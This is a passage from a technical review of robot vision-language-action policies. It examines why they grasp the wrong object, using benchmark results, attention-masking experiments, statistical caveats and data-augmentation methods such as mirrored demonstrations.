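In an easy scene, a policy can succeed using only part of the instruction. If the lemon is the only yellow thing on the table, "yellow" is enough. InstructMove makes this harder by adding plausible alternatives. In one group of tasks, the target is among five objects of other kinds. In another, it is with two objects of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material. In a third, the instruction identifies one of two objects of the same kind by its position relative to something else. Each cell gives the percentage of trials in which the hand came within a set distance of the requested object, then the percentage in which it lifted that object. The first row gives the reach rate for a robot that goes to one of the candidates at random.

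| Policy | One of six kinds | One of three variants | One of two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| pi-0 | 34 / 4 | 44 / 5 | 36 / 2 |
| pi-0.5 | 82 / 57 | 81 / 62 | 46 / 15 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76 / 17 | 76 / 7 | 50 / 1 |
| Motus | 41 / 10 | 69 / 17 | 51 / 2 |

Motus is a policy that also predicts how the scene will change. On the kind and variant tasks, pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 clearly use the instruction. On the position tasks, the policies' reach rates are 46% to 51% with two candidates, which is no better than chance and gives no sign that "left of" or "behind" had any effect. These tasks used a different robot arm, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

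Zhao and colleagues examined the 18 trials in which pi-0.5 failed to reach the target among six kinds of object. In 15 of them, it lifted another object that shared a salient feature with the target, such as its colour or shape. For "yellow lemon" it went to a yellow bottle of lotion, and for "stubby sharpener" to a cube-shaped object. They conclude that the policy responds to one word of the description without tying the whole description to one object. The examples fit that conclusion well, but the count of 15 is harder to judge because they don't report how many of the five distractors in a typical scene shared some feature with the target. If most scenes contained several, a robot choosing at random would often pick one.

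Homes are also cluttered, and Guru and colleagues tested the effect of clutter directly. In their hand count, described earlier, wrong-object errors occurred in 26% of all trials, or 36% of those in which the gripper touched something. The policies (pi-0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero) had not been trained in these simulated rooms. When more than one other object was close to the target, the wrong-object rate was about 30%, and these errors accounted for almost the whole drop in success. With five or more objects nearby, the success rate was less than half the rate with none.

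Some of the rise in wrong-object errors with clutter could occur even if the robot always aimed correctly, because just touching another object can count as an error. More neighbouring objects mean more chances to touch one, and a person watching the video may not always be able to tell an accidental collision from a deliberate reach.

The three policies also tended to succeed on the same scenes. If their successes were independent, all three would be expected to succeed together in about 5.5 of 1,000 scenes, but they did so in 38. All three had been fine-tuned on DROID, and only about 17% of 396 sampled DROID episodes had four or more objects near the target. Guru and colleagues suspect that this shared training data explains most of the failures. The overlap alone can't prove it, because policies trained on different data could also fail on the same difficult scenes.

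### How precise are these figures?

The two InstructMove results for pi-0.5 were 74 of 100 trials with the original instruction and 72 of 100 with another visible object. Repeating the same test would give different results by chance. The usual 95% interval for 74 out of 100 is about 65% to 82%, so the difference between the two results could be due to chance. At this level, two policies tested on 100 separate trials each would need to differ by around 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The interval is far wider with ten trials, as in Fang and colleagues' real-arm tests, where three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

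Most large differences in this section pass that test easily. Chance does not explain a fall from 100 to 2, or a split of 4.7% against 83.6% over 2,500 trials. The order of the policies in the LIBERO-CF table is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent trials, because the 50 trials of each task resemble one another and there are only 50 tasks.

Jiang and colleagues checked how often published claims of a new record meet this standard. Most papers report only an average, and whether a gap between two averages is significant depends on which trials each policy won. So for each comparison they calculated a lower limit, below which the gap can't be significant whatever the individual trial results, and an upper limit, above which it must be. The gap was above the upper limit for 19.8% of the record claims on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on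 RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the remaining claims fall between the limits and may still be true, but the trial results that would decide them are unpublished. LIBERO is also the most popular of the five benchmarks, with 79 papers reporting results on it in March 2026 alone.

Even a precise benchmark score may reflect only a narrow set of conditions. In the most common version of the CALVIN benchmark, a robot gets chains of five instructions in a scene with coloured blocks that always start in the same poses. When Jiang and colleagues drew new poses from the range that the policies had trained on, the average number of tasks X-VLA completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14. But on LIBERO, drawing new starting positions in the official way changed success rates by less than a point, because the official range is so narrow. In a SimplerEnv task, they reversed the instruction so that the yellow block had to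 go on the green one. Scores fell most for the two weaker policies of the four they tested, although both versions of the instruction were about equally common in the training data.

### What a wrong item could mean in a home

All these benchmarks count any wrong object as one failure. InstructMove's simulated objects include fruit knives, razors, scissors and pill organisers as well as lemons and mugs. A robot that brings a razor instead of a toothbrush gets the same zero as one that brings a lime instead of a lemon.

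In a home, a person with poor eyesight might ask for a box of painkillers and be handed the blood-pressure tablets that usually stand in that spot. The people who most need the robot's help may be the least able to notice such a mistake, especially when the grasp is smooth and the box is about the right size. If the requested item is absent, lifting something else is worse than not moving, because the person can at least tell from an empty hand that something went wrong. Objects such as blades and hot pans must also be held in the right place. Even when Guru and colleagues' policies lifted the right object, they often held it in the wrong place, and success roughly halved when the test required a suitable grip, such as holding a hot pan by its handle.

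Telling one person's belongings from another's is harder still, because two toothbrushes or two phone chargers may differ only in who owns them, which no camera image shows. None of these benchmarks tests ownership, since each instruction identifies its target by something visible. The robot's best clue may be where each person usually keeps their things. Relying on position would then be correct, but only until someone rearranged the shelf.

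The rates above come from simulation and laboratory arms, not households. Counterfactual tests are designed to provoke errors, whereas a household rate would depend on how often the familiar action is wrong. As an invented example, suppose that a robot takes the wrong object in 2% of ordinary requests and in 65% of requests that go against its habits. It would err about 5% of the time in a home where one request in 20 goes against its habits, and about 21% of the time in a home where three in ten do. Its benchmark score would be the same for both homes, because benchmarks measure the two error rates but not how often each kind of request occurs.

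Guru and colleagues compared their simulated trials with 295 real ones in cluttered scenes, and five policies ranked in the same order by success. The rate of wrong objects could still differ between simulation and real arms. Guo and colleagues tested nine policies, but not pi-0.7, a later member of the pi family. They mention that it reportedly follows instructions better after training on more varied data.

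## Does a robot that errs follow the scene, the instruction or the object?

A robot that fetches the wrong item may have ignored the request or responded to it in the wrong way. Suppose people recorded two sets of demonstrations in a kitchen, one in which they always fetched soup from the middle of the counter and one in which they always fetched milk from the left. Later, someone asks for the milk when the counter looks as it did in the soup demonstrations, with soup in the middle, butter on the left and milk on the far right.

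A robot with a scene shortcut repeats what people usually did in this scene and takes the soup. A robot with an instruction shortcut associates the word "milk" with a place on the left, so it reaches there and takes the butter. Only a robot that finds the milk in the current image reaches to the far right, where the milk is.

Changing the request, as here, is one way to tell these robots apart. Another is to move the object, for example by swapping the soup with the butter and then asking for the soup.

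| What the robot follows | Soup scene, request for milk | Soup and butter swapped, request for soup |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Middle (soup) | Middle (butter) |
| Instruction | Left (butter) | Middle (butter) |
| Object | Far right (milk) | Left (soup) |

Swapping the objects exposes both shortcuts but doesn't separate them, because the soup's training place is also where the arm usually goes in that scene. Asking for the milk instead separates them only in some layouts. If the milk is on the left, where it stood in its own demonstrations, a robot using the instruction shortcut would pick it up and appear to succeed. If the milk stood in the middle in its own demonstrations, that robot would reach for the middle, just as a robot using the scene shortcut would. Both coincidences occur in LIBERO's grocery scenes.

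### Where the gripper first closes

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of trial on six VLAs in LIBERO-Object, where each of the ten grocery items stood in one of two places whenever it was the target. For the changed requests, they picked five pairs of scene and request in which the three possible destinations differ. They recorded which object was nearest the gripper when it first closed, so a clumsy grasp of the right carton still counted as going to it.

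The table shows the results for the changed requests. TurboVLA is a small VLA built for speed, and pi-0-FAST is a version of pi-0 that outputs movements as a string of codes. The few trials missing from the table had other outcomes.

| Policy | Trials | Scene's usual object | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
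| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| pi-0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| pi-0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| pi-0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The gripper closed first on the requested object in only two of 1,000 trials. All six policies had learned from LIBERO demonstrations, but three had a scene shortcut and the three from the pi family had an instruction shortcut. Picking the wrong object therefore doesn't show that a policy ignores the instruction. Pi-0 responded to the new words in nearly every trial but never picked up the requested object.

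In the moved-object trials, five of the policies went back to the old spot. Within the pi family, pi-0.5 closed on the moved object in 42 of 200 trials and pi-0 in none. In a separate test in LIBERO-Goal scenes, Zhang and colleagues moved a bowl, a wine bottle or a block of cream cheese to an empty spot. Pi-0.5 reached the object in every trial when the move was under 20 cm, in 55% at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% beyond that. Pi-0 reached it in 42.5% of trials when the move was under 20 cm and in none at longer distances. Both policies can evidently adjust a familiar reach a little, but they succeed less often when the object is moved farther.

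### Two routes from words to movement

Either pi-0.5 usually failed to locate the moved object, or it located the object but something else controlled the arm. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues blocked some of the information flow within the network.

A VLA cuts its camera images into patches and its instruction into pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. The movements that it is about to output have tokens too. In every layer of the network, each token updates itself with a weighted average of information from other tokens. These weights are called attention. Token i gives token j the weight

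exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

where s_ij is a score for how relevant j is to i. For example, if an action token scores an image patch of the milk at 2, the word "milk" at 2 and a patch of bare counter at 0, the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Attention masking removes chosen tokens from the sum. With the word masked, the milk patch gets 0.88 and the counter 0.12. The image, the instruction and everything that the network has learned stay the same, but the action token can no longer read the word.

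The instruction can reach the action tokens by two routes. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction. On the image route, the image tokens attend to the instruction and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens, so the patches that show the milk can carry the information that it was requested. Zhang and colleagues cut each route in every layer and checked that the cuts were complete. With the image route cut, for instance, shuffling the words of the instruction did not change the image tokens.

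The table gives pi-0.5's results in 200 trials with moved objects.

| Route cut | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Cutting the image route removed every reach to the moved object, so pi-0.5 does use its ability to find objects. Cutting the direct route from the words more than doubled those reaches, so that route had been pulling the arm back to the old spot. The fourth row shows that this gain depended on the image route.

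The reaches in this table are counted more strictly than the 42 above. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object where other items had stood in training. Zhang and colleagues left out reaches in those two tasks because they might have been shortcuts, but kept all 200 trials in the total, so the strict count could not exceed 120. Out of 120, reaches rose from 24% to 53%. Finished tasks can outnumber reaches because they were counted in all five tasks.

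With both routes cut, no words reach the part of pi-0.5 that generates movements. In 86 trials the arm still closed its gripper where the requested object had been during training, and in 74 it closed at the other training location. The robot's tendency to reach for familiar spots therefore doesn't depend entirely on the instruction, which may explain why 61 trials still ended at the old spot when only the direct route was cut.

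In the original scenes, pi-0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route cut. In a repeat, it did so in 213 of 250 trials with the image route cut. Either route is usually enough when objects are where they were in training, so training on the demonstrations did little to favor one over the other.

To see what the direct route carries, Zhang and colleagues gave the image tokens and the action tokens different instructions. When the image tokens received a request for orange juice and the action tokens received a request for a second item, the gripper first closed at the second item's training place in 16 of 50 trials. It never did so when both groups received the orange juice request. With soup as the requested item, the second request only weakened the gripper's tendency to go to the soup's training place. These are just two tasks, but they support the idea that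 the direct route links an item's name to a place.

The same cuts did not help pi-0, which reached the moved object in none of its 200 trials under either cut. Its attention may explain why. In pi-0.5, the tokens of an object's name gave the moved object's patches 6.4 times the attention of an average patch, whereas in pi-0 they gave it 0.8 times. This difference existed before either policy trained on LIBERO. Even in pi-0.5, the name "BBQ sauce" drew little attention to the BBQ sauce, and weakening the direct route did not help the arm reach it. So a grasp at the old spot can mean that the policy hasn't located the object, or that it has located the object but was still drawn to the old spot, and watching the arm doesn't reveal which.

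Masking is an unnatural intervention because pi-0.5 never trained with part of its input blocked, and these trials were all simulated. But the two masks pushed the arm in opposite directions, which general damage to the network would not explain. Zhang and colleagues later adapted the masks to steer pi-0.5 while it runs.

### A familiar movement toward the wrong object

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied whole movements in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They ran the official LIBERO version of pi-0.5 in 381 simulated trials, changing the verb, the object, the destination or several of these at once. In LIBERO-Object, they kept the instruction the same and moved the objects. A person watched each video and labelled what the arm had done.

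| Suite | Trials | Scene's usual task | Another demonstrated task | Mixture of tasks | Followed the change | Nothing coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In 264 of the 381 trials (69%), the arm repeated a behaviour from the demonstrations that nobody had asked for in that trial. Only 4% of trials looked like confusion. In 90 trials, the familiar movement could still have been right, because the target had shifted only slightly or the instruction just described its location in new words. In the other 291 trials, the share of unrequested familiar behaviour was 87%. A second person labelled 117 of the videos and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the behaviour was familiar.

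In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, the arm's behavior depended on how the instruction was changed. It kept to the usual task in 27 of 33 trials with a new verb, but carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 trials where several parts of the instruction changed. A policy that ignored the words would have kept to the usual task in both cases.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the policy looks up the practised instruction that most resembles the new one and carries out its movement:

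k(ℓ) = the j for which d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j)) is smallest,

where ℓ is the new instruction, ℓ_j is the j-th practised one, f turns an instruction into numbers and d is the distance between two sets of numbers. "Put the plate on the cabinet" is close to "put the bowl on the cabinet", so the arm puts the bowl there, which Chen and colleagues saw pi-0.5 do. A larger change can make a different practised instruction the closest match. According to this model, doing the scene's usual task needn't be a scene shortcut. The words may have changed too little to select anything else.

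The arm tracked the position of objects rather than replaying fixed coordinates. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped the named item with another one and then shifted that other item by 10 cm. The arm followed the wrong item to its new position and picked it up in all nine. Nine trials is a small sample, but two other results fit this one. When Chen's team shifted only the correct item by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 trials. When Zhang and colleagues moved a target by less than 20 cm, pi-0.5 reached it in all 40 trials in LIBERO-Goal scenes and in 179 of 200 in a similar test with LIBERO-Object items. This tracking makes the error harder to spot, because someone watching a robot adjust its hand to a bottle would naturally assume that the bottle was the intended target.

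### Swapping the internal state

pi-0.5 computes an internal state from the images and the instruction, then uses that state to generate movements. Chen and colleagues examined 45 LIBERO-Goal trials in which the arm had carried out a demonstrated task other than the one instructed. They compared the internal state in each trial with the states that the ten practised instructions would have produced in the same scene. In 34 trials, the closest match was the state for the task the arm actually did. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

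A match like this is a correlation, so they also replaced the state. At every step of one LIBERO-Object task, they gave the arm the state computed from the first image and the instruction of another task. They ran four trials for each of the 50 ordered pairs of tasks in which the second task's item was present in the scene. The hand ended nearer that item in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 trials without the swap. The swap redirected the hand in all four trials for 25 pairs and in none for 21. In GR00T N1.7, a similar swap redirected 121 of 200 trials.

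None of the redirected arms finished the second task, which is unsurprising because the substituted state never updated and so contained no current view of the scene. That state also contained both the images and the words of the second task, so the swap doesn't show which of them redirected the arms.

In a smaller test on recordings from a real UR5e arm, Chen and colleagues swapped either the instruction part or the image part of the state in versions of pi-0.5 that they had trained on that arm. Swapping the instruction part switched the predicted movement to the other target in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about a fifth for the image part. The arm never carried out these predictions, so the test doesn't show whether visual feedback would have corrected them.

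### The new target stays readable

*Encoded but Not in Control* reaches a different conclusion about the same policy. In each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, Jiang and colleagues replaced the target's name in the instruction with each other item's name in turn. They did the same on a real arm with six layouts of the same six objects. They counted a trial toward an item if the arm made a committed approach to it or tried to grasp it. The policies FastWAM and LingBot-VA learned to predict future camera images as well as movements.

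| Policy | Setting | Went to the old target | Went to the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | Simulation | 86.5% | 13.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 96.5% | 1.3% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 96.3% | 1.8% |
| pi-0.5 | Real arm | 80.8% | 10.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real arm | 94.2% | 4.2% |

In these errors, the robot performs the wrong task smoothly and competently. On the real arm, pi-0.5 completed the old task in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. The two policies that predict future images did no better than the others.

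The words still affected the policies. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, pi-0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. They then tested whether the new target's identity survived inside the network, using linear probes. They averaged the numbers in the instruction's tokens to get one list per trial and stacked the lists into a matrix X. A second matrix Y recorded which item the current instruction named. The probe is the set of weights W and offsets b that makes

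‖XW + b − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible, where the last term keeps the weights modest. On examples that had not been used to fit it, the probe identified the requested item almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning.

This rules out the explanation that fine-tuning had erased the requested item's identity, but the test is easy to pass. The tokens come from an instruction that contains the item's name, so the probe may only be recovering a word. It does not test whether the policy can find that item in the image. Zhang and colleagues also make this point, and their measure of where attention from the item's name goes comes closer to testing that ability.

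Jiang and colleagues show one attention map, in which attention from the tokens for "BBQ sauce" stays on the tomato sauce. This example may not be typical, because Zhang and colleagues found that pi-0.5's name attention worked poorly for BBQ sauce in particular.

Two further measurements may explain why the name had so little influence. Jiang and colleagues estimate that instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the input to pi-0.5's action tokens on LIBERO, and about 10% on the real arm. After fine-tuning, differences in the instruction tokens also depended more on the scene and less on the requested item. The researchers don't claim that either caused the errors. The share of input is particularly weak evidence, because a small input can determine which of two bottles the robot picks.

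### An error in how LIBERO-PRO delivered instructions

Studies that change the instruction depend on the policy receiving the new wording. Chen and colleagues describe a fault in the released code of LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. Each altered task has a file containing the new instruction, but the code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the old one. The policy therefore received the old instruction while the benchmark scored it on the new one. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

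The fault affects two of the benchmark's test types, those that reword the instruction and those that ask for a different task. In both, the policy still receives the original instruction, so a policy that followed it perfectly would score well on the reworded tests and poorly on the changed tasks. Low scores on the changed tasks therefore can't be used to judge instruction following if they came from the uncorrected code.

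With the correction, pi-0.5 scored 91% to 99% on reworded instructions across the four suites, so it does tolerate rewording. On changed tasks, it scored 53% on Spatial, 21% on Goal, 17% on Long and 11% on Object. To check that the Object tasks were possible, Chen and colleagues wrote a script that read the delivered instruction and was given every object's position. It completed 90 of 100.

The faulty code doesn't affect tests that change the objects but keep the instruction, such as the trials in which Zhou and colleagues shifted the starting positions, removed the salad dressing or replaced it with soup. It may have affected the trials in which they replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx". If those strings went through the same code, the arm fetched the salad dressing because the policy still received the instruction to fetch it. Chen and colleagues don't list which published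 results used the faulty code.

The fault doesn't seem to have affected Zhang and colleagues' results, even though they use LIBERO-PRO. The pi policies changed destination when the request changed, so they must have received it. Zhang and colleagues' success rates for pi-0.5 on changed tasks (10.6% on Object, 23.4% on Goal and 54.8% on Spatial) are also close to the corrected rates.

### Two studies disagree about pi-0.5

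Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues each changed the instruction in LIBERO-Object scenes without moving anything. One study found that pi-0.5 mostly followed the new instruction but went to an outdated place, and the other found that it mostly stuck with the scene's usual object.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of pi-0.5 | Released LIBERO version | Trained on all of LIBERO, exact version not named |
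| Requests | Five, with three distinct destinations | All 50 possible in the ten scenes |
| What counts | Nearest object when the gripper first closes | Committed approach or attempted grasp |
| Scene's usual object | 18% | 86.5% |
| Requested object | 1% | 13.0% |
| Requested object's training place | 78.5% | Not counted separately |

The wording can't explain the gap, because replacing the item's name in a LIBERO-Object instruction produces exactly the instruction that the policy practised for the other item, and Zhang and colleagues also used practised instructions. This makes the result from Jiang and colleagues hard to fit into the lookup model, since the arm still did the old task even though the new request exactly matched a practised instruction. A fault in delivering the instructions, like LIBERO-PRO's, is also an unlikely explanation, because random sentences lowered pi-0.5's success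 in the same study.

The choice of requests explains part of the gap. Judging from the distances that Zhang and colleagues report, five of the ten items had one training place and the other five had another. According to the list of items in each scene, the requested item shared its training place with the scene's usual item in 20 of the 50 requests that Jiang and colleagues used. In those 20, a policy that followed only the instruction would go to the requested item's training place and find the usual item there, so it could appear to stick with the old target in 40% of trials. Fang and colleagues' counts of contact with the usual object have the same ambiguity wherever two items shared a training place.

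But 40% is far from 86.5%, and the two studies seem to disagree even about the requests they share. Jiang and colleagues used every possible request, including the five that Zhang and colleagues used, which make up a tenth of the total. In Zhang and colleagues' trials of those five, 78.5% of first closes were at a place that held neither the usual object nor the requested one. If Jiang and colleagues' pi-0.5 had behaved the same way, about 8% of all their trials would have gone to some third object. But their two columns add up to 99.5%, which leaves only about 0.5% for such trials.

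Scoring might explain the difference. An arm could close its gripper at the requested item's old place, miss, and then go for the usual object. Zhang and colleagues would record the grasp at the old place, while Jiang and colleagues might record the move toward the usual object. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they treated trials in which the arm approached two objects or an object they didn't track.

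The policies may also differ. Chen and colleagues probably used the same version of pi-0.5 as Zhang and colleagues, because the two groups' success rates after object swaps are within two points of each other on all three suites that both tested. Jiang and colleagues used a public version where one existed and otherwise trained their own. Training choices can greatly affect success rates. When Chen and colleagues trained pi-0.5 on LIBERO's original demonstrations with its language model frozen, its success rate on changed Spatial tasks was 22%, compared with 53% for the official version.

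The studies do agree on how rarely pi-0.5 reached the requested object. When Zhang and colleagues ran LIBERO-PRO's changed requests on LIBERO-Object, it did so in 13.0% of 500 trials, the same rate as in the other study. Ten of those 13 percentage points came from a single scene, in which the requested soup was where it had been in training.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that one policy can have both habits. In LIBERO-Long, where the scene usually identifies the task, pi-0.5 did the usual task in 56 of 72 trials and a different demonstrated task in two. In LIBERO-Goal, where only the words can identify the task, it did the usual task 55 times and a different demonstrated task 44 times. A policy may rely on whichever cue distinguished the tasks in its demonstrations. This explanation can't settle the dispute over LIBERO-Object, where the scene and the instruction each identify the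 task, so a policy could learn to rely on either.

Running all 50 requests on the released version of pi-0.5 and recording every object the gripper closes on would probably resolve the disagreement. Neither study did this. The only target-replacement counts from real arms are from Jiang and colleagues, who did not report whether the arm went to where the requested object had been in training. Whether the robot follows the scene or the instruction affects which demonstrations are worth collecting. Correcting a scene shortcut takes demonstrations of several different requests in the same scene, while correcting an instruction shortcut takes demonstrations of the same request with the object in different places. Chen and colleagues' training method supplies the second kind of variation.

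## Can better demonstrations prevent wrong-object grasps?

The people who recorded the soup and milk demonstrations could try to fix their robot by recording more. So far, the soup has always been in the middle of the counter and the milk on the left, and each scene has been paired with only one request. The table shows which rules would still fit all the recordings after different additions.

| Added demonstrations | Do the scene's usual task | Go to the word's usual place | Find the named object |
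|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Same request, object in new places | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Same scene, other requests | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Fits |

Changing the soup's position rules out only one of the shortcuts, and varying the requests rules out only the other. The demonstrations must therefore vary both, so that the robot has to move differently for the same request in some scenes and for different requests in others.

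Mutual information can measure how well demonstrations meet these requirements. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses I(a; ℓ | o), the number of bits that the instruction ℓ adds about the action a once the robot has seen the scene o. It is 0 if each scene comes with only one request, and 2 if four equally common requests in one scene call for four different movements. The corresponding measure for moved objects is I(a; o | ℓ), which is close to 0 if each object always stays in its place.

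### More of the same

Chen and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations help by training pi-0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of LIBERO's demonstrations, for 30,000 steps each. The table gives success rates in per cent, over 500 trials per cell. In the swap tests, objects or destinations swapped positions while the instruction stayed the same.

| Suite | Original tasks, all data | Swapped, 25% of data | Swapped, 50% | Swapped, 100% |
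|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.0 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Object | 97.8 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 23.8 |
| Goal | 93.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 40.2 |
| Long | 94.4 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

Four times as many demonstrations made almost no difference on three suites. Scores fell on LIBERO-Object, but this is weak evidence that more data does harm, because each figure comes from a single training run and scores on that suite varied a lot between runs of a similar recipe. Letting the policy practice the original tasks by trial and error in the same scenes did not help either. Its scores on swapped objects and changed requests moved by less than four points.

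### Mirrored scenes

Equivariant Counterfactual Training makes new demonstrations out of old ones. A program mirrors a recorded scene in the simulator, so that, for example, a bowl on the left of the table is now on the right, and mirrors the gripper's path to match. The robot's base stays where it is, so the arm has to bend differently to follow the new path, and a controller works out how by replaying it. The program records the arm's actual movements and keeps the run only if the arm completed the task.

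Suppose the kitchen counter with the cup and the bowl is 100 cm long. In the first demonstration, the cup is at 20 cm and the bowl is at 30 cm, so in the mirrored one they are at 80 cm and 70 cm. The rule "go 10 cm left of the bowl" now sends the hand to 60 cm, 20 cm from the cup, so a single mirrored demonstration exposes the error. Sliding the cup and bowl along the counter together would not expose it, because that rule and "go to the cup" would still send the hand to the same place.

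Training then takes each demonstration together with its transformed version. If s and a are the original scene and action, and s′ and a′ the transformed ones, each update tries to lower

L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′),

where L is the usual imitation loss and ℓ is the shared instruction. A rule that always makes the same movement for the same words can't fit both terms. If the right movements are 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right, the best single answer under a squared loss is to stay still, and it misses both targets by 10 cm.

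The table gives pi-0.5's average success over the four suites, in per cent, from three training runs of each version.

| Training data | Original tasks | Swapped positions | Changed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO's demonstrations | 95 | 36 | 21 |
| Plus transformed demonstrations | 95 | 56 | 30 |
| Plus transformed demonstrations, trained in pairs | 96 | 59 | 28 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the new data rather than the pairing. Even the best version failed 41% of the swap tests, compared with 4% of the original tasks. It improved much less on changed requests, as expected, because the method keeps the instruction fixed. The benefit also depends on the policy. Training on the transformed data raised GR00T N1.7's success rate on swapped positions from 1% to 38% in LIBERO-Spatial but only from 0% to 7% in LIBERO-Object.

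The policy continued to rely on cues that the new data did not vary. Every instruction in LIBERO-Spatial names the same black bowl, and mirroring a scene does not change that. When Chen and colleagues named another object in the instruction, the policy still picked up the bowl, as it had before. When they named a new destination, however, it completed the old placement in only 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the official pi-0.5. They attribute this to LIBERO-Goal, which pairs the same destination words with different places.

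### A mirror that made things worse

An early version of the method mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different movements, but the most prominent things in the image stayed in roughly the same regions. The policy had to learn two movements for the same instruction and nearly the same image. If it couldn't tell the images apart, it could only guess which movement to make.

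Mirroring from left to right kept success at 93%, and adding a shift to the front-back mirror raised it to 97%. This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation, since the shift made the two versions easier to tell apart. But visible differences alone did not teach the policy to find swapped objects. In these early runs, each trained on one suite, the policies that kept their ordinary skill succeeded in only 1% to 8% of swap tests. The larger gains came when the researchers trained on all four suites together.

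### Existing pairs and a real arm

Some datasets already contain the pairs that this method needs. The CALVIN benchmark has several scenes with the drawer, slider, switch and button in different positions, so "open the drawer" requires different movements in different scenes. Chen and colleagues paired such demonstrations from three scenes and tested pi-0.5 in a fourth. It completed all five tasks in a row in 76% of sequences, up from 58% with ordinary training. Models trained on constructed scenes reached 66% without pairing and 71% with it, but they had time to see only about a quarter of their enlarged dataset. Each result comes from one training run. A drawer is also hard to mistake for a switch, so these results mainly show that the arm learned to reach the right place.

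The same researchers tested a real UR5e arm by asking it to pick one of four objects on a table (a Coke can, a coffee can, a sweet or a purple cube) and put it in a box. They trained each policy on 400 demonstrations. One policy had 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout, and the others had 25 per object in each of four layouts, which people set up and demonstrated by hand.

| Training | Original layout | New positions | Coke and coffee cans swapped |
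|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 20 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 12 of 14 |
| Four layouts, in pairs | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 20 of 20 |

The rise from 3 to 30 successes is far too large to be due to chance, but the further rise to 35 could be. A second policy, trained on only a quarter of the single-layout data, did about as badly as the one trained on all of it, succeeding in 1 of 50 trials at new positions compared with 3 of 50. The box's position also changed in these trials, so some failures may have come from missing the box. The test with swapped cans is more relevant to wrong-object grasps. For that test, the researchers retrained the four-layout policies without the layout that happened to match the swapped arrangement. But they counted only completed tasks, so a failure does not show which can the arm took.

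### Simulated variety for a real robot

Researchers can also vary the objects in simulation and use the simulated demonstrations to train a real robot. The InstructMove project by Zhao and colleagues has a library of 1,757 virtual household objects. For a test on a real arm, they recorded 200 demonstrations with the five target objects. They also generated simulated demonstrations with many other versions of the same five kinds of object, varying the lighting, the table texture and the arm's starting pose. They fine-tuned pi-0.5 on four mixtures of these demonstrations and ran 50 real trials for each mixture, with at least five similar-looking objects around the target.

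| Training demonstrations | Reached requested object | 95% interval for reach rate | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 real | 19 of 50 | 26% to 52% | 11 of 50 |
| 200 simulated | 26 of 50 | 39% to 65% | 11 of 50 |
| 2,000 simulated | 28 of 50 | 42% to 69% | 15 of 50 |
| 2,000 simulated and 200 real | 34 of 50 | 54% to 79% | 18 of 50 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows for reaching is clearly larger than chance would explain. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between 200 real and 200 simulated demonstrations to varied objects, but a gap of seven trials out of 50 is too small to establish that. Each set also has ten trials per object, so the intervals probably understate the true uncertainty.

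The best mixture had 11 times as many demonstrations as the 200 real ones, so its advantage may come from quantity as well as variety. Lifting improved less than reaching. In every row, the arm lifted the object in only about half of the trials where it reached it, so the extra data seems to have helped mostly with choosing where to go.

### Choosing among the demonstrations at hand

The book-pulling robot's data already contained the right examples, but in the wrong proportions. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) trained it on 120 demonstrations. In 60, the book stood alone in front of a white background and the person pulled it out horizontally. In the other 60, another book lay on top and the person pulled vertically. The background was white in 20 of these and dark in 40.

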